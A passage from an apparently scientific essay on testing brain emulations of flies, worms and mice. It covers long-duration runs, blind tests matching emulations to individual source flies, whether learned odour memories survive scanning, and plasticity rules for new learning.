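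Short tests favour models that would drift or get stuck if left running. Guan and colleagues ran some of their leg circuits for five minutes. In one of the two flies, the real wiring kept opposing muscles coordinated for about 4.2 minutes at a time, compared with 11 to 16 seconds for the two best rewired networks. A ten-second clip might not have shown this difference.

Running the emulation for several days would also test for processes such as sleep, hunger and the body clock. For *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data*, McKenzie-Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2025) filmed 47 flies at 100 frames a second for up to a week. The flies became more active before the lights came on, and almost stopped grooming their wings and hind legs at night. A model that only reacts to its surroundings would not become more active before the lights came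 on. However, a programmer could easily add a timer to produce this effect, so a daily rhythm would not show that the model has a fly's body clock. The flies also lived on sugar in unusually warm chambers, and half were dead by the fifth day. Researchers would have to give the emulation the same conditions, or film healthier flies.

### Can enough behaviour pin down the causes?

Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that the sphinx had to perform only one task. A model that must walk, court, fight, sleep and learn, all with the same settings, has fewer ways to succeed. Cao and Yamins called this contravariance in 2024, arguing that harder tasks have fewer solutions and that those solutions are likely to be more alike.

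*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a version of this idea for certain types of artificial network. It shows that two minimal networks that solve the same hard task must have closely related internal activity. Each signal in one network is a weighted sum of the signals in the other. This is a strong result, but neither brains nor models with large trained decoders are likely to be minimal. A neuron in one network could also correspond to a mixture of many neurons in the other, so silencing it might have no simple equivalent there.

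There is some evidence that training a network to imitate an animal's movements can produce brain-like activity. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes a virtual rat that researchers trained only to copy the movements of real rats. Its network's activity matched recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum better than the alternatives the researchers tried. However, a network without a rat's wiring is still a simulation rather than an emulation.

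*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a related proof that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it copes well with a large enough range of changes to it. The proof covers what the agent knows about the world, but not how its brain works. A fly and a robot could both learn that sugar lies behind a wall, but store that knowledge in completely different ways.

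Jin and colleagues found that the connectome's advantage grew on harder tasks, as contravariance might predict. Rewiring added 2.2 degrees of error when the fly walked straight at 3 centimetres a second and 5.3 degrees on the sharpest turns. The difference was smaller in relative terms, because rewiring increased error by about 40% on that straight walk and about 60% on the turns, and the increase was already near 60% on a slower straight walk. Lappalainen and colleagues' visual models are a clearer warning, because some models whose motion detectors preferred the wrong direction did the task almost as well as those with the correct preference. A harder task might have eliminated them, but nobody knows how hard it would have to be.

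## Can a test tell one animal's emulation from another's?

A human emulation would have to match a particular person. If a back-up copy made from someone's brain scan were a healthy human mind with somebody else's temperament, the project would have failed. Comparing an emulated animal's behavior with what flies or mice generally do can't detect this kind of failure. Zanichelli and colleagues left the preservation of personality out of their survey.

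Individual animals differ in behaviour, as humans do, so researchers can test whether an emulation reproduces a particular individual before anyone emulates a human. Biologists use the term "idiosyncrasy" for a stable behavioural trait that distinguishes an individual from others of its species and strain. The best animals for the test are nearly identical. If they came from different strains, judges might match an emulation to the right animal just by recognising its strain. Inbred animals of the same sex and age, raised in the same conditions, share almost all their genes and much of their experience. Their remaining differences come mostly from chance events in development and small differences in experience. If an emulation reproduces these differences, it must have got them from the scan.

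This kind of test also avoids much of the trouble with Eon's fly. Several emulations can share one virtual body and interface, so a consistent difference between them has to come from the brain models. If the controller could make any brain model walk, all the emulations would walk the same way.

### Flies with different habits

A fruit fly in a small Y-shaped maze turns left or right each time it crosses the centre, often hundreds of times an hour. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (2022) pooled 12 years of these experiments. On average the flies turned right 49.6% of the time, but individuals varied widely, and some turned the same way about nine times in ten.

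Researchers need many turns to measure a fly's bias. A fly with no preference that makes only 25 turns will often turn right 40% or 60% of the time by chance, since the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. With 400 turns, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 points. Most of the flies that seemed to turn only one way had made fewer than 50 turns.

A fly keeps its bias for life, but the offspring of two left-biased flies are not left-biased. The bias is unrelated to differences in leg length, the direction the gut twists, or how the fly folds its wings, which suggests that it comes from the brain. Silencing certain neurons in the central complex, a region involved in planning movement, makes the biases in a group of flies more extreme.

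The bias also depends on the lighting. When researchers switched the lights on and off every 15 minutes for four hours, each fly's bias in the light was consistent, with a correlation of 0.84 between the first and second halves of the experiment, but the correlation between its bias in the light and in the dark was only 0.51. Some flies preferred left in the light and right in the dark. An emulation would have to reproduce both preferences, so one maze can test two partly independent traits.

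Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced a different habit to the wiring of the brain. They put flies in an arena with a black stripe on either side and a water-filled trench that kept them from reaching the stripes. The flies walked back and forth between the stripes, some on a narrow, straight path and others wandering. When the team retested the flies on other days, the results correlated with the earlier ones at 0.74 to 0.77. Inbred flies varied as much as others, and the offspring of the straightest walkers wandered as much as the offspring of those that wandered most.

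The trait depends on the dorsal cluster neurons, visual cells whose axons cross from one side of the brain to the other. Chance plays a large part in where each axon ends up, so the number that reach a visual area called the medulla often differs between left and right. The team tested 103 flies, imaged these neurons in each, and compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy. The more lopsided a fly's wiring in the medulla, the less it wandered, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the 1,332 pairs of measures were bound to correlate by chance, but a correlation this strong is very unlikely to have arisen that way.

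Experiments also support a causal link. Blocking the neurons' signals eliminated the correlation. Making the neurons more lopsided improved the flies' aim, as did depriving one eye of vision.

Preferences between odours are harder to measure. Honegger, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave inbred flies three minutes in a tunnel with a different odour at each end, as reported in *Idiosyncratic neural coding and neuromodulation of olfactory individuality in Drosophila*. The flies' choices varied more than they would if every fly had the same underlying preference. But a fly's score on one test only weakly predicted its score on the next, with a correlation of 0.23 after ten minutes, 0.35 after three hours or a day, and 0.24 after four days. The same odour also produced somewhat different brain activity in different flies.

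Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, measured preference and brain activity in the same flies. The activity of projection neurons, which carry odour signals deeper into the brain, explained 20% of the variation in preference among 69 flies. The activity of the sensory neurons that send them signals explained 3%, no more than expected by chance. This suggested that the differences between flies arise at the synapses between these two types of neuron. In another group of 53 flies, the density of Bruchpilot, a protein found at the sending side of synapses, explained about 9% of the variation, but the link wasn't statistically significant among the 31 flies set aside to check it.

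### Which differences could a scan capture?

Churgin and colleagues list several other fly behaviours that researchers have linked to small structures in the brain. A detailed enough scan could show all the structures in this table.

| Trait | Structure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Walking straight towards an object | Left–right asymmetry in the axons of the dorsal cluster neurons | Explains about 45% of the variation, and interventions support a causal link |
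| Turning left or right | Left–right asymmetry in the synapses of neurons that leave the central complex | Explains about 4 to 6%, and stimulating one side more than the other shifted the average bias |
| Preferring one odour to another | Density of synapses in two of the units that process odours | Explains about 9%, with weak support in the flies kept aside |
| How much a male sings in courtship | Number of synapses between two types of neuron, pC2l and pIP10 | Correlation |
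| Delay before taking off | Extra branches on one group of neurons | Correlation |

Walking towards an object looks like the best trait to try first, because it is stable and has a known cause in the wiring. Most of the variation in turning and odour preference has no known structural cause. Some of it is measurement noise, and some may come from neuromodulators. When Honegger and colleagues gave flies a drug that blocks serotonin production, their odour preferences became more alike. Giving flies a chemical that the body turns into dopamine made their preferences more varied.

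Some individual differences are obvious in the anatomy. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that the H-neurons connect to only one side of a paired structure in about 95% of flies, and to both sides in the other 5%. A researcher could tell some flies apart from their scans. Building an emulation that turns such differences into the right behaviour is harder.

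Churgin and colleagues came close to testing this with a leaky integrate-and-fire model of the antennal lobe, the fly brain's first centre for processing odours. They took the wiring of its 3,062 neurons from one mapped fly and varied it at random to create thousands of simulated flies. Varying the sensory neurons or the density of their synapses produced patterns of difference like those among real flies, but smaller. However, none of the models represented a fly whose preference the team had measured. A good next experiment would be to measure the synapses in one fly's antennal lobe, put those values into the model, and see whether it predicts which odour that fly preferred. The team has already used expansion microscopy to image individual synaptic sites in eight flies after testing their preferences, but eight flies were too few for a statistical analysis.

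### Worms, fish and mice

Genetically identical worms raised in the same conditions also behave differently from one another. Harel, Ali Nasser and Stern (2024), in *Mapping the developmental structure of stereotyped and individual-unique behavioral spaces*, tracked about 2,200 worms throughout development and recorded about 1.2 billion postures. The worms' behaviour followed a common course, but some individuals departed from it in their own ways. Altering the worms' neuromodulators or surroundings affected when these individual patterns appeared.

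Earlier work had found that some lasting differences in how worms forage depend on serotonin. *Early-life experience reorganizes neuromodulatory regulation of stage-specific behavioral responses and individuality dimensions* links such differences to a worm's early experiences. Worms are the cheapest animals to scan in large numbers, but a map of their synapses might miss much of what distinguishes one worm from another.

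Fish might suit the test better. According to *Environmental and Molecular Modulation of Motor Individuality in Larval Zebrafish*, researchers have found left or right biases in genetically identical fish as well as in flies. Researchers can record activity in most of a zebrafish larva's brain before scanning it, so if an emulated larva turned the wrong way, they could look for the point at which its brain activity first departed from the recording.

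Individual differences between mice seem to grow with age. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, an annotated edition of a 2013 paper, describes 40 female mice of one inbred strain that lived together in a large enclosure for three months. Twenty antennas picked up signals from a tag in each mouse's neck. The researchers scored how evenly each mouse spread its time around the enclosure and kept a running total over four 24-day periods. The variance between the mice's totals grew 22-fold from the first period to the last.

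Early roaming did not reliably predict later roaming, so new differences between the mice had largely replaced the old ones. If every mouse had kept the same habits, its total would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown 16-fold, which could account for much of that increase. But the mice that roamed most at the start would then also have roamed most later. Mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. An emulation of one of these mice should match the adult it was made from, and recordings from the animal's youth would be a poor guide to how that adult behaves.

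Other mouse traits are more stable. The Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry's *Individual differences in mice* (2019) describes a method for measuring personality in mice that live in groups. The researchers tracked around 60 behaviours in groups of four male mice. They used an algorithm to look for combinations of behaviours that varied as much as possible between mice and as little as possible within each mouse. The resulting traits were related to gene activity in the brain.

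Researchers could use this method to choose which traits to test in an emulation, provided they used other mice to make the choice. But social traits would be awkward to test because a mouse's behaviour depends partly on its cage-mates. An emulated mouse would need convincing virtual companions, and faults in the companions could be mistaken for faults in the emulation.

### A blind matching test

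A test with flies could work like this:

1. Researchers raise 20 flies of the same inbred strain, sex and age in the same conditions. They record each fly on the same set of tasks in at least two sessions, on different days.
2. They pick five of the flies at random, then preserve and scan their brains.
3. The builder receives the five scans under code numbers but no recordings of any of the 20 flies. The builder has to use the same method, virtual body and interface for all five, and can tune them only on data from other flies.
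4. Researchers run each emulation many times on the same tasks.
5. Judges who don't know the codes compare each emulation with the recordings of all 20 flies and name its source. The judges can be people or software, but they have to settle on a method before they see the emulations.

A judge who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of matching any one emulation and a (1/20)⁵ chance, or about 3 in 10 million, of matching all five. If the five answers must be different flies, the chance of matching all five is about 5 in 10 million. Partial success would also be informative, because guessing would produce three or more correct matches only about once in 860 attempts, and two or more about once in 44.

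Including the 15 unscanned flies makes it much harder to match all five emulations by luck. With only the five source flies as candidates, a judge who had to use each name once would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing so. Recording an extra fly costs much less than scanning one.

The judges also need practice on real flies. They could try to match each fly's second session to its first, without being told which fly is which. If they match only 12 of the 20 flies, nobody should expect them to match every emulation.

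The test should also check whether the judges need the emulation. Someone who knows about the dorsal cluster neurons could measure their asymmetry in each scan and predict how straight the fly walks. The emulations should do better than such predictions, or at least correctly predict some traits that nobody has a formula for.

Faulty scans could create differences between emulations that did not exist between the animals. If damaged sections remove more synapses on the left of the brain than on the right, an emulation might turn to one side even if the fly did not. Differences in reconstruction may also partly explain the weak sugar response in Minnick and colleagues' model. Researchers could emulate the same fly twice, from separate reconstructions of the same images, and see whether the two emulations behave alike.

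They could also raise the flies in conditions that make them easier to tell apart, since standard laboratory conditions tend to reduce individual differences. *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* found that male flies raised with spiders varied more in their turning than flies raised without them (0.11 compared with 0.08 on a measure of spread). But flies raised in more eventful surroundings may also learn different things, and researchers would need a separate test of whether an emulation keeps what its source animal learned.

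Scanning the whole brains of five flies would be expensive, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe data on structure and activity from the same individual as "exceptionally rare". A cheaper trial could scan only each fly's visual system and test only how straight the fly walks between stripes. The rest of the model would be the same for every fly.

### How well could a perfect emulation do?

An animal doesn't behave in exactly the same way every time, so even a perfect emulation can't match one session perfectly. Suppose a fly's score in a session is

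X = T + E

where T is its lasting trait and E is everything that changes from session to session, including luck. The trait's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation between flies' scores that comes from T:

ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Two sessions with the same fly have only T in common, so the correlation between them is an estimate of the reliability, ρ. Averaging many runs of a perfect emulation cancels out the session-to-session variation and leaves T. The correlation between T and a single session with the real fly is √ρ, or about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5. A single run of the emulation has its own random variation, which lowers the expected correlation to 0.5.

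Researchers should therefore judge an emulation against this ceiling rather than against 1. For a trait with a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.65 would be excellent, and a correlation of 0.9 in a large test would be a reason to check whether the builder had seen the recordings.

Churgin and colleagues made a similar correction for their flies. They estimated that brain activity would have explained 46% of the variation in odour preference, instead of about 20%, if their measurements had been free of noise and drift. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 6% to 90%.

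Reliability also determines how many traits the judges need. Picking one fly out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits, where each bit halves the list of candidates. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one session can provide at most −½ · log₂(1 − ρ) bits about a trait, where ρ is the trait's reliability. Dividing 4.3 by this limit gives a rough minimum number of independent traits.

| Trait | Correlation between sessions | Ceiling for a perfect emulation | Traits of this quality needed |
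|---|---|---|---|
| Turning bias in the light | 0.84 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Walking straight towards an object | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Hypothetical trait | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9 |
| Odour preference, a day apart | 0.35 | 0.59 | 14 |

The figure for turning bias comes from comparing the two halves of one experiment, so it may be too optimistic for recordings made on different days. Judges using the minimum number of traits would still make some mistakes. A test that relied on one habit, however stable, would have little chance of matching all five flies.

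Recording more sessions raises the ceiling. The reliability of an average over k sessions is k · ρ / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one session, so four odour tests instead of one would raise it from 0.35 to 0.68, and the ceiling from 0.59 to 0.83. This works only if the scores vary because of noise. If the preference itself is changing, the average does not describe the fly's current preference. Honegger and colleagues' correlations were no lower after four days than after ten minutes, which suggests that noise caused most of the variation over that period.

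### Why a good emulation might fail

The trait could come from the body. A fly with one weak leg may veer to the left, while a perfect emulation of its brain would walk straight in a standard virtual body. Researchers could scan the legs as well and build a separate body for each fly, but then a correct match might come from the body alone. Running every brain model in every body would show whether the trait depends on the brain or the body.

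Flies may also behave differently depending on their hunger and gut bacteria, which a brain scan would not fully record. Researchers can reduce the problem by feeding the flies on a fixed schedule and using only traits that persist across several days.

Stability depends partly on the brain. *Stability of olfactory behavior syndromes in the Drosophila larva* found that interfering with one set of neurons in the antennal lobe made individual larvae respond less consistently to odours, while interfering with any of seven types of sensory neuron did not. So an emulation could start with the right habits but lose them too quickly because of a fault in the circuits that keep them stable.

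Two flies' brains could also differ and still produce the same habits, just as the different lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues modelled produced similar activity. An emulation of one fly would then match the other equally well, and judges couldn't tell which fly it came from. A correct match is therefore evidence mainly about the parts of the brain that affect the tested traits.

The scan kills the source animal, so researchers can't test the animal on a better task later. They should therefore record it doing many more tasks than the first test needs, and continue until shortly before the scan if its habits are changing. They should also withhold some of the recordings from the emulation's builder until the emulation is finished.

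## Does the emulation keep what the animal had learned, and can it still learn?

Researchers can teach a fly that a certain smell means an electric shock, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids the smell. They can also try to teach the emulation something new. An emulation can pass either test and fail the other. If its connections never change, it could keep every memory in the scan but be unable to form another. An emulation with good rules for learning could learn as quickly as a real fly even if the scan missed all of the source animal's memories.

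### Did the lesson survive the scan?

Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of training an insect before scanning it takes some care to turn into a fair test. If every fly learned to fear the same smell, a builder could make all the emulations avoid it without finding a memory in any of the scans. Different flies therefore need different lessons, chosen at random. With 12 flies and four odours, the experiment could work like this:

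1. For each fly, researchers draw one of the four odours at random. They pair that odour with shocks and present the other three without shocks, so all the flies smell the same odours and get the same number of shocks.
2. A day later, they check that each fly avoids its odour, and replace any that don't.
3. They preserve and scan the brains in random order, so that a fault in one batch of scans can't line up with one of the lessons.
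4. The builder works from coded scans, as in the matching test, without knowing the lessons. Any recordings of the flies' brain activity have to come from before the training, because later ones could give the memory away.
5. Researchers let each emulation choose between the odours many times, restoring it to its scanned state before each choice. Judges then name the odour they think its source had learned to fear.
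6. The researchers do the same with emulations of a few control flies, which had the odours and the shocks at separate times.

The control flies show which odours flies avoid without having learned to. They also show whether the method produces false memories, because an emulation of a fly that learned nothing should have no learned response to the odours.

A judge who guesses has a one in four chance with each fly, and so should get three right on average. The chance of getting exactly k right is

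C(12, k) · (1/4)ᵏ · (3/4)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k flies out of 12. Adding up the chances for 9, 10, 11 and 12 gives about 4 in 10,000, so nine correct answers would be convincing. Seven or more would happen by luck about 1.4% of the time. Because the researchers draw separately for each fly, these figures hold whatever pattern of guesses the judge uses.

Even a perfect set of emulations might not score 12, because some of the flies may not have learned. NeuroBriefs' *Your Fruit Fly Makes Decisions Differently Than That Other Fruit Fly* (2026) describes experiments in Taiwan in which the same trained fly did not always make the same choice, and some flies were much more consistent than others. Suppose a fly that remembers avoids its odour 75% of the time, and a fly that doesn't avoids it 50% of the time. If researchers accept flies that avoid the odour in at least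 four of five choices, they accept 63% of the flies that remember, but also 19% of those that don't. More choices would help tell the two groups apart, although smelling the odour repeatedly without a shock may weaken the memory. If 2 of the 12 flies had learned nothing, a perfect method would get about 10.5 right on average.

### Where a fly keeps an odour memory

To pass, the emulation needs the engram, the physical trace that the lesson left in the brain. Researchers know a lot about where flies keep odour memories. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* explains that the main site is the mushroom body, where each odour activates a different small group of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells. Dopamine neurons bring in signals about rewards and punishments. They and the mushroom body's output neurons divide the Kenyon cells' axons into 15 compartments.

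If the fly is shocked while smelling an odour, dopamine weakens the synapses between the active Kenyon cells and the output neurons in certain compartments. Some output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance. When the approach signal for an odour weakens, the avoidance signal outweighs it and the fly avoids that odour.

This helps the experiment, because the four lessons should affect the synapses of four different groups of Kenyon cells. However, a synapse can weaken by releasing less transmitter, which doesn't change the synapse counts that most whole-brain models rely on. Some traces are easier to see. After flies formed a long-term memory of an odour paired with a reward, researchers found that the part of the mushroom body where odour signals arrive had more of the synaptic clusters that respond to that odour.

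Researchers could start with a cheaper version of the test by scanning only the mushroom body. Takemura, Tran and colleagues have already mapped all 983 neurons in three of its compartments. Researchers can't tell from a single map which synapses learning has changed, so they would need maps from several flies whose training they know.

An emulation could also contain a memory and fail to use it. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* (2026) proposes that in fly larvae, the dopamine neurons' synapses onto Kenyon cells form memories, while their synapses onto output neurons may control whether the larva retrieves them. If an emulated fly ignores the odour it should fear, researchers should check whether its output neurons respond differently to that odour than to the other three odours. If they do, the emulation has the memory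 but isn't using it correctly.

### Engrams in mice

In mice, researchers can mark the neurons that are active during a lesson and switch them on again later. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments in which the marked neurons also became sensitive to light. When researchers shone light on them, mice froze in fear in a place where nothing bad had happened. Researchers have also created a false memory by reactivating the neurons marked in a harmless box while shocking the mouse somewhere else. An emulated mouse could take a similar test if the scan showed which neurons were marked.

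Finding the neurons doesn't reveal what changed in them. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, looked for these changes using a marker visible under an electron microscope. They gave mice foot shocks in an unfamiliar box and marked the hippocampal neurons that had been active. A week later, they imaged a block of tissue from each of three mice. Each block held about 200,000 synapses but was about one four-millionth of the brain. In this tissue, neurons from area CA3 send signals to neurons in area CA1.

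The marked neurons had no strong preference for connecting with one another, although under Donald Hebb's classic theory, neurons that are active together during learning should strengthen their connections with each other. About 85% of the contacts from marked CA3 axons were with unmarked CA1 neurons, and unmarked axons had a similar pattern. But marked axons had about 1.6 times as many boutons (the swellings where an axon forms synapses) that contacted several points at once. Their boutons were also nearly twice the usual volume, and the spines they contacted (small bumps on the receiving neuron) were about 1.3 times the usual volume, whether or not the receiving neuron was marked. None of these changes appeared in two mice that visited the box without being shocked.

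Learning leaves traces in a mouse's brain that a scan can capture. From these traces, researchers could tell that a neuron had probably taken part in learning, but not what the mouse had learned. Anyone building an emulation who filled gaps in the scan by assuming that these neurons connect to each other would have got the wiring wrong. The marked CA1 neurons were also harder to make fire, and an ordinary scan would miss this change if it lies in their ion channels.

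Other experiments support Hebb's theory. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes work using fluorescent labels, in which fear training led to larger and denser synapses where labelled CA3 neurons contacted labelled CA1 neurons. It isn't clear why the results differ, though the teams labelled and measured the synapses differently. An engram also may not be uniform. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) divide one engram into separate groups of neurons in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*.

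### Can a memory survive preservation?

Preserving a brain chemically stops all its activity, so a memory that depended on continuous activity would be lost. Long-term memories probably don't depend on it. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) points out that people keep their memories after operations in which surgeons cool the body deeply and stop the circulation, and brain activity ceases for a time. The paper also cites a finding that spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places when the tissue warms up. If a brain got cold before the chemicals fixed it, a scan might therefore show far fewer synapses than the living animal had.

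The most direct test of memory after preservation used worms. Vita-More and Barranco (2015), in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, exposed young worms to the smell of benzaldehyde for eight hours, which makes them more attracted to it as adults. The next day, they cooled some of the worms in liquid nitrogen so fast that no ice formed, and froze others slowly. Nearly all the fast-cooled worms survived, compared with about 20% of the slowly frozen ones. As adults, the surviving trained worms moved towards benzaldehyde about twice as strongly as untrained worms, and about as strongly as trained worms that had never been preserved.

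*Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the study's authors, reports that nobody has independently replicated this result. The result also doesn't show that a map of synapses would capture the memory. The revived worms still had all their molecules as well as their wiring, so the memory could have been in something the map would leave out.

At least one kind of worm memory seems to depend partly on things outside the worm. *Extracellular vesicles aid in the transfer of long-term associative memory* reports that worms trained to associate an odour with heat no longer showed the memory after being washed. The memory required something the worms had released into their surroundings. A brain scan would not capture this, so flies are probably a better choice for the first retention test.

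For larger brains, the usual proposal is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain with chemicals and stores it at a very low temperature. Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation* recounts that Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy won a $100,000 prize in 2018 for using it to preserve the connectome of a large mammal. The prize was for preserving structure, and nobody can revive a chemically fixed animal to test its memory, so researchers have to read the memory from the scan or emulate the brain.

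### Reading a memory from a map

Reading one memory should be easier than emulating the whole animal. In 2009, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung suggested trying it with birdsong. A male zebra finch learns a song when young and sings it much the same way for life. While he sings, neurons in a brain area called HVC fire in a fixed order, perhaps because each group excites the next. If so, researchers could work out the order from the wiring alone and compare it with recordings from the same bird.

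Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. An early description of the project (Brain Preservation Foundation, 2019) gave a mouse's fear of a sound as an example of a simple memory to decode. Identifying one of four odours would recover only two bits per fly, so people might disagree about whether it counted as non-trivial.

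At a panel the group held in 2025, recorded as Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, experts debated what should count. Michał Januszewski of Google thought it would be enough to find the number and length of the syllables in one finch's song, and that this wouldn't require a whole brain. Another speaker wanted researchers to tell apart several songs in the same bird. Sven Dorkenwald of the Allen Institute also liked the birdsong test, but guessed that the chain of neurons wasn't there. He doubted that researchers could read a memory from even a complete mouse connectome.

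No winner of the prize had been announced by early December 2026. Asgarova (2026), in *Decoding the Inactive Engram*, a review focused on the fruit fly, concluded that current methods can't read memories from structure even in small animals. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025) used electrodes in living people's brains to decode memories of a video they had watched once, but that doesn't show that the same information could be read from a scan of dead tissue.

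Neuroscientists disagree about whether an emulation would keep what the animal had learned. A 2016 forum, *What is memory?*, reported a "clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories. But *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) called the evidence on that question still inconclusive. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. Only 46% agreed that a non-trivial memory could in principle be read from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included individual molecules, and 32% disagreed.

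Survey respondents also estimated how likely it was that a brain preserved by the prize-winning method would retain enough information to decode some memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people may have held a view near the median. The 33 researchers recruited for their work on engrams gave a lower median than the others (30% compared with 50%), though the difference could have been due to chance. Only 7% of those invited in the larger group and 12% of the invited engram researchers responded, so the results may not represent the field.

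Respondents' median estimate of the probability that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if the builder had activity recordings only from other animals, and 62% with recordings from the same animal. For the retention test, researchers could build each emulation both ways, using recordings made before the lesson, to see how much recordings from the same animal help.

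### Why whole-fly models can't learn

Shiu and colleagues' model of the whole fly brain would fail a test of new learning because its connection strengths never change. Eon's embodied fly has the same limitation, so it would respond to an odour the same way after a hundred punishments as after none.

To learn, a model needs plasticity rules that change its connections. *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* includes a small example, with 72 Kenyon cells, two output neurons, and two dopamine neurons that signal reward and punishment. When a Kenyon cell fires, its synapses become temporarily open to change. A quantity e, called the eligibility trace, keeps track of this. It jumps to 1 when the cell fires and then fades:

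de/dt = −e / τ

If a dopamine neuron fires while the trace lasts, the synapse's strength w changes by

Δw = −α · e · R

where R is the dopamine signal and α is the learning rate. Suppose R is 1. If dopamine arrives immediately, the synapse weakens by α. If it arrives after a delay of τ, the trace has faded to 0.37 and the synapse weakens by about a third as much. After 3τ, the effect is only 5%. Synapses from Kenyon cells that haven't fired recently don't change, so the lesson applies mainly to the odour that came just before the punishment.

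An emulation of an adult fly would need more than this rule, which only weakens synapses and would eventually silence the ones it acts on most. It would also need a way for those synapses to recover. Each of the 15 compartments might need its own values of α and τ, which modellers would have to measure in living flies. Long-term memory may also require rules for growing new synapses. In the mice that Uytiepo and colleagues studied, the marked axons contacted more neurons, which a model can't reproduce by only adjusting the strengths of existing connections.

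The rest of the circuit has to work too, including the sense of smell. Before Minnick and colleagues corrected their model, its sense of smell was overactive, and an odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells. If two odours each activate a random 68% of these cells, then 68% of the cells that respond to the first also respond to the second. A fly like that would learn to fear one odour and then avoid almost all of them, even if its plasticity rule was accurate.

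### Scoring new lessons

Researchers could score the emulation's learning on several measures, using living flies as the standard for each.

| Measure | Test | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Count the pairings of odour and shock needed to produce normal avoidance | Synapses change too much or too little each time |
| Forgetting | Retest after an hour, a day and four days of simulated time | Memories fade too quickly, or never fade |
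| Specificity | Test odours that came without shocks | One lesson spreads to every odour |
| Interference | Teach a second odour, then retest the first and the lesson from before the scan | New memories overwrite old ones |
| Stability | Run the emulation for days without lessons, then retest everything | Memories and innate behaviour drift |

An emulation's learning should be as specific as the animal's. In *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses*, worms learned to ignore butanone, a smell they normally like, and remembered this for up to 24 hours. They remained just as attracted to two other food smells. An emulated worm that lost interest in all three would have failed, even if it learned to ignore butanone at the right speed.

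Tests of stability need long runs because small errors in a plasticity rule can build up. If background activity wrongly weakened a synapse by 0.1% a minute, the synapse would lose only 1% of its strength in a ten-minute test, and nobody would notice. After a day it would have lost 76%, and memories that the scan had captured perfectly could be gone. Researchers should therefore run the retention test on a fresh copy of the emulation, before they let it run for long or teach it anything.

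Researchers can also teach four copies of one fly four different odours, which is impossible with a real fly because it can't be copied. Any difference in how well the copies learn must come from the odours or from random variation in the runs. Researchers can't compare the emulation's new learning directly with its source's, because the source is dead. The best substitute is to measure how quickly the source learns its lesson before the scan, and to compare the emulation with other flies of the same strain on new lessons.

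An emulation might also learn at the right speed by the wrong mechanism. To check, researchers could train the emulation and living flies while silencing the dopamine neurons that carry the punishment signal. If the flies no longer learn but the emulation still does, the emulation's learning depends on something other than those neurons.

### Older memories

A fly emulation that passed all these tests would have kept a day-old association between a smell and a shock. That wouldn't show that a scan can preserve episodic memories (memories of particular events) or memories that have lasted most of a lifetime. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues didn't ask about different kinds of long-term memory separately, so their survey can't show whether neuroscientists expect some to survive better than others.

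A memory's age matters because the brain reorganises its memories over time. Uytiepo and colleagues examined their mice after a week partly because older memories are thought to become gradually established in the neocortex, until the mouse can recall them without its hippocampus. CAN-ACN's *Brain Star Award winner Ali Golbabaei*, which describes a 2025 mouse study, likewise says that the mechanisms for storing and retrieving a memory change over the weeks or months it lasts.

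Researchers could test for this by teaching some mice to fear one of four boxes a week before the scan, and teaching others several months before. Living mice trained at the same times would show how much forgetting to expect. If the living mice remembered both the recent and the old lessons, but judges could identify only the recent ones from the emulations, the method would be losing something that older memories depend on. The neocortex would be a good place to look for the loss.

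## Could builders pass the animal tests without getting the emulation right?

Tests of behaviour, individuality and memory work best the first time anyone uses them. When an emulated fly fails one, its builder will change something and try again. After enough rounds, the pipeline may pass because the builder has fitted it to those tests. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model matches chance features of the data used to develop it and so does worse on new data.

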